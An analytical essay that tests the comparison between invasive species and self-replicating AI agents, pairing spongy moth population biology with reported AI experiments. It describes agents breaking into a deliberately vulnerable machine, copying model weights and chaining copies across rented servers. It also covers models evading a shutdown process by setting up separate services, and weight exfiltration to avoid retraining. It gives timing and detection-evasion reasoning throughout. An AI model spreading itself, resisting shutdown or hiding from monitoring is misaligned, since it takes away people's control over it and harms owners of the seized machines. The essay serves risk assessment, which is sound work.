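# Where the Invasive Species Analogy Breaks Down for Self-Replicating AI Agents

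## The comparison and how to test it

An invasive species is an organism that people have moved outside its native range, deliberately or by accident, and that then reproduces unaided, spreads and does damage. A self-replicating AI agent sets up working copies of itself without human help, and those copies can do the same. Agents have already done this in laboratory experiments. Some AI researchers and commentators compare such agents, or advanced AI generally, to invasive species. In their view, people create or release the AI, it multiplies, and then nobody can get rid of it.

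Invasion biology has more than a century of records on how introduced populations grow, why some fail, and what it costs to contain the rest. If AI agents resemble introduced organisms in the relevant ways, part of that knowledge applies to them. If they do not, it could lead people to watch for the wrong signs, or to trust a control method that works on insects for reasons that do not apply to software.

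An agent consists of several parts, and a working copy needs all of them. The weights are the file of learned numbers that makes up an AI model. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, so an agent built on one may not need to carry them along. The harness is the ordinary software that lets the model use tools, keep notes and act. The instructions are the text that tells the model what to pursue. The agent also needs hardware, because inference, the running of a trained model to produce output, takes processors, memory and electricity. A "copy" here means a new running agent that an earlier one has set up and that can act on its own, so a duplicate of the weights on an unused disk does not count. Rana and Singh (2026) similarly argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulatory assessments should examine the whole system around a model as well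 as the model itself.

Biologists divide an invasion into stages: transport out of the organism's range, introduction somewhere new, establishment, spread, and impact, meaning the harm done. A population is established when it sustains itself without further arrivals. Liebhold and Tobin's 2008 review of insect invasions attributes spread to population growth coupled with dispersal. A population can die out along the way, and its chances of surviving depend partly on propagule pressure, meaning how many individuals arrive and how often. These stages have rough counterparts for an AI agent. Its files cross a network, it starts running on a machine where nobody wanted it, and it is established once its copies replace themselves faster than people shut them down, without anyone launching new ones.

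### Who calls AI an invasive species

AI safety papers have compared AIs to invasive species since at least 2023. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, did so in an appendix to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), where a table contrasts two pictures of the danger. In the older picture, the AI that matters is a single system in a leading laboratory's server room. In the "evolutionary" one, many AI agents act in the world, Hendrycks likens them to living things, and the dangerous ones appear as "selfish or an invasive species". A few months later, Hendrycks and two colleagues wrote in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that "AIs could become like an invasive species, with the potential to out-compete humans". In their account, people hand over influence bit by bit, perhaps without ever deciding to, and end up as a displaced second-class species, without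 any AI having to escape. The comparison concerns impact, the last stage of an invasion, and has little to do with how a population of copies would get started.

The phrase reached a wider public in 2026, when *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, argued that AI systems able to undergo Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. TechRadar's headline, *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, attributes the phrase to experts in quotation marks, but the article never repeats it or names anyone who said it. Its biological examples are bacteria that resist antibiotics and pests that resist pesticides. Supercar Blondie's *Scientists warn AI could become capable of Darwinian evolution and keep adapting* attributes the comparison to the researchers themselves. Their abstract instead uses the terms "breeder" scenarios and "ecosystem" scenarios, and the press release from the HUN-REN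 Centre for Ecological Research quotes Viktor Müller on how hard evolving systems will be to control. The phrase therefore most likely came from a headline writer.

The substitution changes the claim. Resistance to pesticides evolves when people try to kill a population and some individuals survive, and it evolves as readily in native pests as in introduced ones. Invasion is the arrival of a population where it was not before, so an AI agent might show either one without the other.

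Elad Gil, a technology investor, draws a related contrast in the blog post *AI Safety: Technology vs Species Threats*, which does not use the word "invasive". Gil separates "technology level risk", in which AI is a tool that people misuse or that malfunctions, from "species level risk", in which AI becomes a digital life form that competes with humanity. Gil thinks technology level disasters may kill many people but humanity would survive, since in the worst case people can shut down every data centre and start again. Species level risk begins when AI systems write improved versions of themselves and reproduce. Natural selection then favours the systems that grab the most computing power and energy, without anyone choosing which ones reproduce. Gil does not think this is enough to cause catastrophe, because as long as AI acts on the physical world mainly through people, an AI that killed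 everyone would perish too. Gil places the point of no return at advanced robotics, when machines can build their own factories and no longer need people.

The literature sometimes treats the invasive species as a rival that displaces people and sometimes as a pest that adapts to the pesticides they use on it. For an agent that copies itself from machine to machine, earlier questions are more pressing: whether a population of copies can establish itself, how fast it spreads, and whether anyone can remove it. Invasion biologists also have their best data on these questions.

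### The spongy moth

Much of that data concerns the spongy moth, *Lymantria dispar*, which was called the gypsy moth until 2022. *Recent Developments in Lymantria dispar Spread* (Walter and Liebhold, 2023) describes its spread through North America as arguably the best-studied biological invasion in the world. The moth's caterpillars eat the leaves of more than 300 kinds of tree and shrub, especially oaks, and several consecutive years of heavy feeding often kill a tree.

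Étienne Léopold Trouvelot, a French artist and amateur entomologist interested in silk, was rearing the moths at home in Medford, Massachusetts, when some escaped in 1868 or 1869. *Slow the Spread* (Coleman and Liebhold, 2023), a Forest Service report on the insect's history and management, describes its life cycle. The moth has one generation a year. Eggs need a cold period before they hatch in spring, the caterpillars feed for six to eight weeks, and the adults, which do not eat, live for about a week. Females of the strain Trouvelot brought over cannot fly, so they attract males with a scent. Each mated female lays a single mass of a few hundred to a thousand eggs close to where she emerged. She may lay them on a branch or a rock, but also on a garden chair or the underside of a car.

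Nobody complained for about 12 years. Such a delay between arrival and rapid spread, which biologists call a lag phase, is common. *Spotlight on the invasion of a carabid beetle on an oceanic island* cites Kiritani and Yamamura's average of 11.8 years for 35 non-native insects. In *Growth of newly established alien populations*, Liebhold and Tobin (2006) estimate that residents would notice the caterpillars only once the colony was a hundred to a thousand times denser than the handful that escaped. At the species' typical growth rates, a thousandfold increase takes three to four years, which explains part of the delay. Liebhold and Tobin suggest that bad luck in some years and the difficulties that small populations face account for the remaining eight or so.

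A similar delay occurred in Arkansas. Around 1982, somebody drove a recreational vehicle there from an infested part of New Jersey, probably with between 10 and 100 egg masses stuck to it. Nobody set traps in the area regularly, and the colony wasn't found until 1992, when about a hectare of forest was bare. By then it covered 17,604 hectares, but three years of spraying eradicated it.

The Arkansas vehicle was not an isolated case. People carry egg masses across whole states, much farther than the moth spreads naturally. Young caterpillars drift on the wind on silk threads, usually no more than a few hundred metres, and *Spongy Moth* (2025), from NAISMA, an association of invasive species managers, puts natural expansion at only a few miles a year. Ecologists call this combination stratified dispersal. Most of the population advances slowly while a few individuals jump far ahead and found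 colonies, which grow until they merge with the main front. The Forest Service page *Gypsy Moth Spread in North America* puts the front's speed at 9.5 km a year for 1900 to 1915, 2.8 km for 1916 to 1965, and 20.9 km for 1966 to 1989. For part of the slow middle period, from 1923 to 1941, the government maintained a barrier zone from Canada to Long Island in which crews attacked every colony they could find.

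Its present-day successor is the Slow the Spread programme, which federal and state agencies have run nationally since 2000 along the edge of the infested area. It depends on traps baited with a synthetic version of the female's scent, which catch males where the population is far too sparse for anyone to notice a caterpillar. According to Coleman and Liebhold, crews monitored an average of about 67,800 traps a year between 2000 and 2020, and monitoring takes up nearly 60 percent of the budget. The traps detected about 730 small, isolated colonies ahead of the front each year, and the programme's decision software recommended treatment for 13 percent of the cases it flagged. Treatment covered less than one percent of the main trapping zone annually. Most of it was mating disruption, in which aircraft spread so much artificial scent that males fail to find females. In 2012 managers set traps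 3 km apart instead of 2 to save money, but found that the wider grid missed new colonies. Two years later they restored the old spacing in the half of the zone nearest the front.

Over those two decades the front advanced by an average of 2.6 km a year, compared with a historical 19.6 km. That is a reduction of 87 percent, against a target of 60 percent, though a US Forest Service news item puts it at 83 percent. The programme was probably not responsible for all of the reduction. The front advanced 9.6 km a year in the northern region but retreated 2.3 km a year in the central one, where suitable trees are sparse, and Walter and Liebhold report that summer heat has slowed or stopped the moth at its southern edge. In 2008 the front moved 18 km, almost as fast as before the programme. Still, after more than 150 years the moth occupies only about a third of the American territory that would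 suit it.

### Five quantities

The reproduction number is the average number of an individual's offspring that survive to reproduce. If it stays below 1, the population shrinks. A spongy moth may lay a thousand eggs, but nearly all of the young die, so a colony rarely grows more than tenfold per generation. Liebhold and Tobin assume that a growing colony multiplies about 7.3-fold per generation.

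Generation time is the average time from a parent's start to its offspring's start. The moth's generation time stays at one year because its eggs require a cold period.

Together these two set the growth rate, which is how fast a population multiplies per unit of time. If *R* is the reproduction number and *T* the generation time, the growth rate is approximately

*r* = ln *R* / *T*

For the moth, the growth rate is ln 7.3 divided by one year, or about 2 per year. Halving the moth's generation time would double that rate, while doubling its reproduction number would raise it by about a third, because the rate depends on the logarithm of the reproduction number.

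Growth also drives spread. In the simplest model, which the ecologist John Skellam published in 1951, a population that grows at rate *r* and scatters at random advances at a constant speed

*c* = 2√(*rD*)

where *D* measures how far individuals scatter. Liebhold and Tobin take *D* from an experiment on drifting caterpillars, 0.003 square kilometres per generation. With *r* = 2 the formula yields roughly 150 metres a year. The front has moved more than a hundred times as fast. Storms and wandering colonies can account for some of the gap, but much of it comes down to cars, trailers and garden furniture.

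Carrying capacity is the largest population that the available resources can support. It is hard to define for the gypsy moth because the moth's numbers fluctuate so much. In *Allee effects and pulsed invasion by the gypsy moth* (2006), Johnson, Liebhold and colleagues used a working definition, the density above which a population is more likely to fall the next year than to rise. They estimated it from years of trap counts at about 687 moths per trap.

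The same counts showed a second, lower turning point at about 17 moths per trap. Populations below it were more likely to shrink than to grow. This is an Allee effect, in which individuals do worse in small populations. When it is strong, as here, a population below a threshold size dies out even where food is plentiful. The main cause in the spongy moth is that males cannot find mates. A flightless female has about a week to attract a male, and where moths are scarce, or where males and females emerge on different dates, many females die unmated. Predators add to the effect.

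The threshold explains much of how Slow the Spread works. Walter and Liebhold point out that managers don't need to kill every moth in a colony. If they push the colony below the threshold and few newcomers arrive, it will usually decline to zero on its own. Mating disruption instead raises the threshold above the colony's density by making mates harder to find.

### When a finding carries over

Philosophers have mostly given up on judging an analogy by counting similarities and differences, as one could easily do for moths and AI agents. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), Paul Bartha repeats an example from Peter Achinstein in which a real similarity has no bearing on the conclusion. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of one colour often gather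 in groups, but no one would conclude that congruent line segments do.

Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, offered a better account in 1966. She arranged an analogy in two columns, with the familiar case in one and the new case in the other. Horizontal relations link a feature of one case to its counterpart in the other, and vertical relations connect the features within a case. Hesse held that the vertical relations must be causal, meaning that the features the two cases share must have something to do with producing the feature one wants to infer. She added that the analogy fails if the new case lacks an essential property or cause of the familiar case. For example, physicists once usefully modelled heat on the flow of a fluid, but Hesse considered the analogy unacceptable once they discovered that heat, unlike the fluid, is not conserved.

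Bartha thinks this is on the right track but too blunt. Which properties are essential depends on the inference, so a difference that undermines one inference may not affect another. Bartha therefore sets two requirements. First, the familiar case must show a clear connection, called the prior association, between the shared features and the further feature to be projected. Second, there must be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the new case, with no critical disanalogy, meaning that nothing the connection depends on is known to be missing.

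A finding about invasive organisms carries over to AI agents only if its cause is also present in AI agents. We have to judge each finding separately. Knowing whether lag phases carry over, for example, doesn't settle whether Allee effects do.

Bartha has an objection that applies to this rule as well. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, and guessed that lightning, too, would be drawn to pointed metal. His argument was good even though he knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to the thirteenth. Strong correlation can sometimes support an analogy when the cause is unknown. It offers little support for AI agents, though, because the correlations in invasion biology, such as the average lag of 11.8 years among 35 insects, hold among living things. Without knowing the cause of the lag, we can't tell whether the corresponding figure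 for software would be years or minutes.

The moth also shows that the rule can be applied with some precision. Its range expands in pulses about four years apart. Johnson and colleagues built a mathematical model of the invasion and found that the pulses depend on both a strong Allee effect and occasional long jumps. When they removed either one, the regular pulses vanished, while changes to most other settings made no real difference. Without both, there would be no reason to expect pulses from a population of AI agents, even if it resembled the moth in many other ways.

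A finding that fails the test may still be true of AI agents. An agent that copies itself needs no mate, so the main cause of the moth's threshold is missing, and the figure of 17 moths per trap gives no reason to expect that a small population of copies will dwindle by itself. Some other mechanism might produce a threshold anyway, but the evidence for it would have to come from AI systems. In intermediate cases, the cause is present but much stronger or weaker than in any animal, and the direction of an effect may carry over while the numbers do not.

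Five differences between AI agents and invading organisms look large enough to matter: the speed of copying and the energy it takes, the ability to plan, dependence on hardware that people build, deliberate concealment, and human origin. Under this rule, none of them counts against the comparison as a whole. Because of its human origin, an AI agent outside anyone's control might be better described as feral, like animals descended from stock that people bred, but the formula for the growth rate has no term for where a population came from. Dependence on human-built hardware directly affects carrying capacity, because the machines that copies can get hold of are the resource that limits them.

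## How fast an AI agent copies itself: the Palisade experiment

A population's growth rate, *r* = ln *R* / *T*, depends on its generation time, *T*. A spongy moth needs a year to produce moths that can breed. A computer can duplicate a file in minutes, and the duplicate doesn't have to grow up, but an agent still needs time to turn that file into a running copy. Its generation time is therefore greater than zero, so its growth rate is finite and can be compared with an animal's. Palisade Research, a security research group in the United States, has measured how long an agent takes to produce a running copy.

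### What the agents had to do

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, report more than 1,000 runs of a test in which an agent on one machine has to take over a second. The second machine runs a web application that the researchers built with one planted weakness, of a type common in real software. An agent that exploits the weakness can read the machine's login details. The prompt gives the agent the target and the goal, and the agent gets no help after that. It must find the weakness, get in, take full control, copy a set of model weights to the machine, install the software that runs them and start the model. Palisade counted a run as a success if the new model answered requests.

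The researchers tested Alibaba's Qwen, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Qwen models are open-weight, so a Qwen agent could copy its own weights. Claude and GPT run only on their makers' servers, so agents built on them cannot access their own weights. Palisade had these agents copy the weights of Qwen3.5-122B instead, a model with 122 billion parameters, or learned numbers. When Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded, the result was a Qwen agent, which is closer to installing another model than to reproducing.

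| Model running the agent | Weights it copied | Took control of the target | Produced a working model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 100% | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 100% | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 97% | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 96% | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 91% | 0 of 85 (0%) |
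| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 94% | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 64% | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 36% | 0 of 25 (0%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 81% | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 58% | 16 of 48 (33%) |

These figures exclude runs in which the model refused the task, and some models refused often. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, so it succeeded in only 15 percent of its runs overall. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124.

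Claude's success rate rose from 6 to 81 percent in nine months mostly because it got better at installing the model after breaking in. Opus 4 took control of the target in all 36 of its runs but usually failed to transfer the weights. GPT-5 got in almost every time but never got a model running. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Palisade links the improvement to progress in both hacking and coding. In these runs, though, hacking was so easy for the Claude and GPT models that nearly all their improvement was in the long, fiddly installation.

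### Fifty-four minutes

Palisade also tested whether the new agents could copy themselves. The researchers saved the state of a machine after Qwen3.5-122B had copied itself there, then started the next run from that state against a target with a different weakness. The success rate fell from 19 percent on the first hop to 9 percent on the second and 6 percent on the third. Agents took control of the later targets in over 90 percent of runs, more often than they did the first target, so the decline came from the copying stage. The weights were the same throughout. The decline might come from how an earlier copy had set up its machine, from the change of target, or partly from chance, since the first-hop figure is based on nine successes.

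The researchers also ran an unbroken chain of replications across four rented machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave a single prompt to an agent running Qwen3.6-27B on the first machine. The agent took over the second machine, set up a copy of itself there and passed the prompt on, and the copy did the same to the third. The chain reached the fourth machine after 2 hours and 41 minutes, when Palisade stopped it with the last copy still working. The three hops took about 54 minutes each on average, within the 30 to 60 minutes that Air and colleagues give for replications in general.

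Within those 54 minutes, the agent looks for the weakness, gets in, moves the weights, installs software, loads the model and checks that it responds. Moving the weights can take much of the time. The Qwen3.5-122B weights are about 119 gigabytes, which take 16 minutes to transfer at one gigabit per second and more than two and a half hours at a tenth of that speed. Some runs failed because the transfer timed out. A smaller model or a faster network shortens the generation time, but not to zero as long as the copy has to carry or download a model and load it. Older computer worms, which had no model to carry, spread far faster. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, expect slower growth on cheap household devices, where a population might take days to double.

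### From one copy to a population

A short generation time doesn't make a population grow if each copy leaves fewer than one offspring on average. Suppose every attempt takes 54 minutes, whether or not it works, and succeeds one time in three, like those of Qwen3.6-27B on the first hop. If each copy makes only one attempt before it stops, perhaps because someone switches it off, it leaves 0.33 offspring on average and the line dies out. With three attempts, a copy just replaces itself on average, and with six it leaves about two offspring.

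Those two offspring don't both appear after 54 minutes. A success may come at any of the six attempts, on average after three and a half of them, or about 3.15 hours. That is the generation time in this example, and it gives

*r* = ln 2 / 3.15 ≈ 0.22 per hour,

so the population doubles roughly every three hours. The figure of 54 minutes applies only to a line that never fails, like the one across the four machines. At one success in three, an unbroken run of three hops should happen about once in 27 tries.

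The moth leaves more offspring per generation than these copies, about 7.3 compared with two, but its population takes about four months to double. The copies multiply about a thousand times as fast, entirely because their generations are shorter. Liebhold and Tobin's thousandfold increase takes a moth colony three to four years, but would take the copies a little over 31 hours.

This result depends heavily on the success rates, which come from easy targets. At the 6 percent rate that Qwen3.5-122B achieved on the third hop, a copy would need 17 attempts, or more than 15 undisturbed hours, to replace itself.

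Palisade has published a simulator that makes a similar calculation. According to The Decoder, it shows Claude Opus producing 13,000 copies in twelve hours, which Palisade calls an upper limit because the simulator assumes an endless supply of machines as weak as the test ones. The simulator also seems to assume that every copy is as capable as Opus 4.6, since an 81 percent success rate compounded over sixteen rounds of 45 minutes yields about 13,000. The copies in the experiment were Qwen agents. If they succeed 19 percent of the time, the same sixteen rounds turn one copy into about 16.

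### What exact copying removes and adds

When an agent copies its weights, the new file is identical to the old one, so the copy has no juvenile stage like the one in which nearly all young moths die. It can do whatever its parent could as soon as the model loads and the software around it works. Most of the failures in Palisade's experiment happened earlier, during transfer and installation.

An AI agent needs no mate, so a single copy can start a population. It also avoids two genetic problems that small founding groups face. A few animals carry only part of their original population's genetic variety, so their descendants may lack traits they need in new surroundings. Those descendants also have to breed with relatives, which brings together harmful gene variants that would otherwise stay masked. Exact copies of an agent's weights lose nothing in this way, however many are made.

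The same is true of the marbled crayfish, an all-female species of near-identical clones that has invaded Madagascar. But a small population of clones or copies can still die out by chance. In the example with six attempts, the lines of about one founder in eight die out, even though the average copy leaves two offspring.

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) argues that a lineage that copies its weight file exactly can replicate but cannot evolve, because natural selection needs differences that offspring inherit. Hintze contrasts this with tiny language models that reproduce by writing out a program, which then trains a new model from scratch. In each of three generations, 14 or 15 of 20 offspring programs matched the parent's exactly. The rest contained errors, all of them fatal. When Hintze added a stretch of text that the program never ran, a harmless mutation appeared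 there and later generations inherited it.

If every copy has the same weights, every copy also has the same weaknesses. Gros Michel banana plants were clones, and a fungal disease ruined plantations of them across Latin America. Palisade's experiment suggests that AI agents may be similarly uniform. Qwen3.5-122B refused none of its 114 runs on the second hop but 327 of 421 on the third, which the researchers attribute to the name of one target, which appeared in the prompt. A spreading population of that model might have stalled at the same point for the same reason. It would not have stalled completely, since the agents went ahead in the other 94 third-hop runs. A language model's output is partly random, so identical copies may act differently.

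Only the weights are identical, however, because Palisade's agents chose different file locations, start-up scripts and settings each time. Two copies would share any flaw in the model itself, but not necessarily a flaw in how one of them was installed. Some of these differences in installation could pass to the next copy along with the files, and Hintze's argument doesn't cover them.

### Earlier tests of ability

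Because Palisade told its agents to copy themselves, the experiment measured their ability to do so and did not test whether they would do it unasked.

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University had already tested whether AI systems could copy themselves. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, they gave 32 systems ten trials each to set up a running copy on a device the system could already access, and eleven succeeded. The success rate rose with model size, from 10 percent for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70 percent for one with 123 billion. An earlier Fudan paper had reported rates of 50 and 90 percent for two models, but a critique, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, found gaps in its statistics. Neither Fudan study required an agent to break into anything.

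The UK AI Security Institute tested the components separately. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland et al., 2025) divides replication into obtaining resources, getting hold of weights, setting up copies, and keeping them running for long periods, and tests these with 86 tasks in 20 groups. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the groups, but in only 9 on the hardest versions. Models could rent machines from cloud providers and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled with the identity checks that some services require and with setting up agents that would last. Black and colleagues concluded that the models posed no credible threat of replicating on their own at that time.

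*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) compares the two studies and rates the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because they point in opposite directions. They conflict less than they seem to, because they tested different things. Pan and colleagues gave their systems a machine to copy onto, whereas Black and colleagues also asked whether a model could obtain one and stay there, so a model might well pass the first test and fail the second. The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it does not include Palisade's result, which adds evidence of a break-in and a chain of copies but doesn't show that a copy can survive for long.

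### Would an agent copy itself unasked?

Researchers have tested whether agents are inclined to copy themselves by giving them ordinary jobs in which copying would help. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), by Zhang and three colleagues, put more than 20 agents in realistic working environments. According to a summary by Air and colleagues, over half of the models tried to replicate under operational pressure. The first version of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a report led by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, used a similar test in which the agent had to keep a busy service running and the instructions never mentioned replication.

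Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) made the test harder in the report's next version. The agent ran as a service on a cluster of machines and was told to stay continuously available while an automatic process kept shutting down its instances. It could add instances to the existing service, where the process would remove them, or set up a separate service that the process could not reach. Of 21 model variants, 18 added at least one instance in some of their runs, but only seven set up a separate service. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 70 percent of runs and Claude Sonnet 4 in 40 percent. Others kept adding instances that the process kept removing, and Gemini 2.5 Flash created far more instances than it needed. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the low scores are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

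These results are weaker evidence of an inclination to reproduce than they may appear. A human administrator with the same orders would also add instances, and nobody would call that reproduction. The studies are not independent either, since the four people who wrote *Dive into the Agent Matrix* all worked on the 2026 Shanghai report. The results do show that an agent may make copies because copies help with its task. Some models interfere with attempts to shut them down, and Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, gives a similar explanation in *All Compute Is Food*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He attributes the interference to a strong drive to complete tasks, not a drive to survive.

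Particular situations can make a model more likely to copy itself. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Greenblatt and others in which Claude 3 Opus, after training on documents that said its makers would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, copied out its own weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in the control condition. They also cite the UK institute, which saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own evaluations, even as measured ability to self-replicate rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025.

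An inclination to reproduce may matter less for AI agents than for animals. A moth inherits its breeding behaviour from ancestors that bred. In Palisade's chain, each copy received the original prompt, which included the instruction to copy. One person can therefore give that instruction to all of an agent's descendants through the first prompt, provided that the model doesn't refuse.

### How soft the targets were

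The main objection to Palisade's figures is that real networks are much harder to attack. Each test machine had one simple weakness and none of the layered protection companies normally install, and an agent that exploited the weakness could read the machine's login details. The agents also knew which machine to attack. Min (2026) reports in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* that the researchers themselves stressed these limits. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts add that a transfer of a hundred gigabytes or more is easy to notice on a monitored network. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence calls the experiment an automated intrusion built from standard steps, and worries more about criminals using such agents than about agents spreading by themselves.

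Air and colleagues concede most of this, but they reply that hacking ability is advancing separately and that their contribution is the copying that follows a successful break-in. This reply supports the generation time well, because once an agent is inside, moving and starting a model takes about as long on a well-defended machine as on a weak one, though finding a way in would take longer. The reply does little to support the success rates, which a real network would lower by an unknown amount. Those rates help determine whether the reproduction number is above or below 1.

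The Palisade researchers argue that large transfers and busy processors may not give a copying agent away, because both are routine wherever people run AI models. They also compare their 30 to 60 minutes per replication with the median of 10 days that companies take to notice an intrusion, a 2024 figure from the security firm Mandiant. That median covers intrusions of every kind, and one that moves so much data might be noticed sooner. But even a much quicker response would leave time for several generations of copies.

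The growth in the worked example also could not last anywhere near ten days. If the number of copies doubled every 3.15 hours, one copy would become four million in less than three days, and each would need a machine with enough memory and a suitable processor. Palisade notes that few servers on the internet have such a processor, and thinks the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory is probably finding machines that are suitable, reachable and vulnerable.

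## What a copy runs on: Anthropic's television boxes

The copies in Palisade's experiment needed data-centre processors, which few machines on the open internet have. This shortage matters for two claims about how AI agents differ from invading organisms. The first is that AI has no metabolism, so it doesn't face the energy limits that every animal does. The second is that an invader survives on its own after it arrives, whereas an AI agent depends on machines that people build, power and repair. Both claims depend on how little an agent can run on. Zhou and Freeman, who work at the AI company Anthropic, investigated this with some of the cheapest computers on sale.

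### Fifteen boxes for one model

Anthropic's researchers used off-brand Android TV boxes, which people plug into a television to stream video. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. A model has to fit in memory while it runs, and the researchers wanted to run a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, which is far too large for one box. They split it across 15 boxes. Each box held some of the model's layers, did its share of the calculation and passed the result on. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, according to *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. A token is a word or part of a word, so a sentence of 20 tokens takes about 50 seconds.

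Nothing copied itself in that test. Zhou and Freeman studied copying on other machines, one stage at a time. Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, had to get inference running on nine types of hardware, including a small hobbyist board, a Mac and a gaming graphics card, and succeeded on eight. Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) points out that the model it installed was Meta's Llama 3.1-8B. Like the Claude agents that installed Qwen for Palisade, it set up a different model from the one it ran on.

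To test the full sequence, the researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and started an agent on one of them. The agent had to find the others, copy itself over and get a model working on each. GLM-5.2, a much larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. No smaller open-weight model completed the sequence. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps individually but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence.

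These tests were easier than replicating in the real world. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the researchers had removed some security steps. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote on X that the test software launched the agents, that their instructions were to spread, and that the target machines didn't require a login. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) also records the complaint that the controlling model ran elsewhere.

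The missing login is less of a problem than where the controlling model runs. Insecure devices are not hard to find, since criminals had already used ordinary malware to take over more than two million household devices in a network called Kimwolf. But a copy has to run on the hardware it has seized, and nobody has yet shown an agent running on television boxes that sets up another agent on television boxes.

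No current model is both small enough to run on the boxes and capable enough to copy itself. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. 爱范儿 gives that rate as 13.7 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. A small model could match GLM-5.2's overall score and still be worse at long installations, where most of Palisade's agents failed.

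### Days instead of minutes

Anthropic estimates that a set-up on the boxes would take 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for the 26-billion-parameter Gemma. As 爱范儿 explains for the Qwen figure, the researchers calculated the time from the speed of real boxes and the amount of computing that the set-up task required. Red Code mistakenly presents the estimates as measured preparation times. They cover only getting inference to run on a new device, and exclude the time needed to find the device and get into it.

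The Qwen estimate is 31 to 57 times longer than Palisade's 54 minutes, and the Gemma estimate is 79 to 167 times longer, even though the 54 minutes covered everything from finding the weakness to checking the new model. Most of the difference comes from the boxes' slow text generation. At 0.39 tokens per second, the Gemma estimate of 71 to 150 hours allows for roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens of reasoning and commands. A machine producing 100 tokens per second would write the same amount in 17 to 35 minutes.

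Such a machine can be inexpensive. *Three 'e-waste' Nvidia V100s hit 100 tokens per second on Qwen 3.6* (Downing, 2026) describes a $1,042 home-built computer with three second-hand data-centre chips. The computer runs Qwen3.6-35B, one of the models that copied themselves in Palisade's tests, and outperforms a $5,399 Mac on long texts. *Running Gemma 4 26B at 5 tokens/sec on a 13-year-old Xeon* (Findley, 2026) describes running the Gemma model from the television-box test on an old storage server without a graphics chip. The power figures in this table are assumptions: 5 watts for each box, 300 for the server and 900 for the home-built computer.

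| Hardware | Price | Model | Tokens per second | Assumed power | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 television boxes | about $825 | Gemma 4 26B | 0.39 | 75 W | about 190 joules |
| Server from 2013 | under $300 | Gemma 4 26B | 5.2 | 300 W | about 58 joules |
| Three used V100 chips | $1,042 | Qwen3.6-35B | about 100 | 900 W | about 9 joules |

An agent that spreads by taking over devices doesn't pay for them, so its spread depends on which machines are already switched on, badly protected and unattended. Television boxes tend to be all three, and slow hardware like this is plentiful. Fast hardware is scarcer and has more attentive owners. Someone who has built a computer from three used data-centre chips will probably notice when it slows down and the fans speed up, and companies that own thousands of such chips track their use closely because idle ones cost money.

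Failed attempts lengthen the generation time further. In another of Anthropic's tests, each new Qwen3.5-9B agent inherited its predecessor's code, software and short notes on what had and hadn't worked. Agents succeeded in setting up inference 45 percent of the time in the first generation and 61 to 84 percent of the time in later ones. If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, an agent on the boxes would need 62 to 113 hours per success at 45 percent and 33 to 61 hours at 84 percent. The weights don't change, so copying them alone would leave out this kind of inheritance. Advice from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, made no measurable difference. According to 爱范儿, the small model often failed to identify what help it needed.

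### Does it have a metabolism?

Like an animal, a copy uses energy for as long as it runs, but somebody else pays for the electricity. If each box draws 5 watts, a copy spread over 15 boxes draws 75 watts, slightly less than an adult human at rest. Setting up another copy in 71 to 150 hours would use 5 to 11 kilowatt-hours, which would cost an American household a dollar or two.

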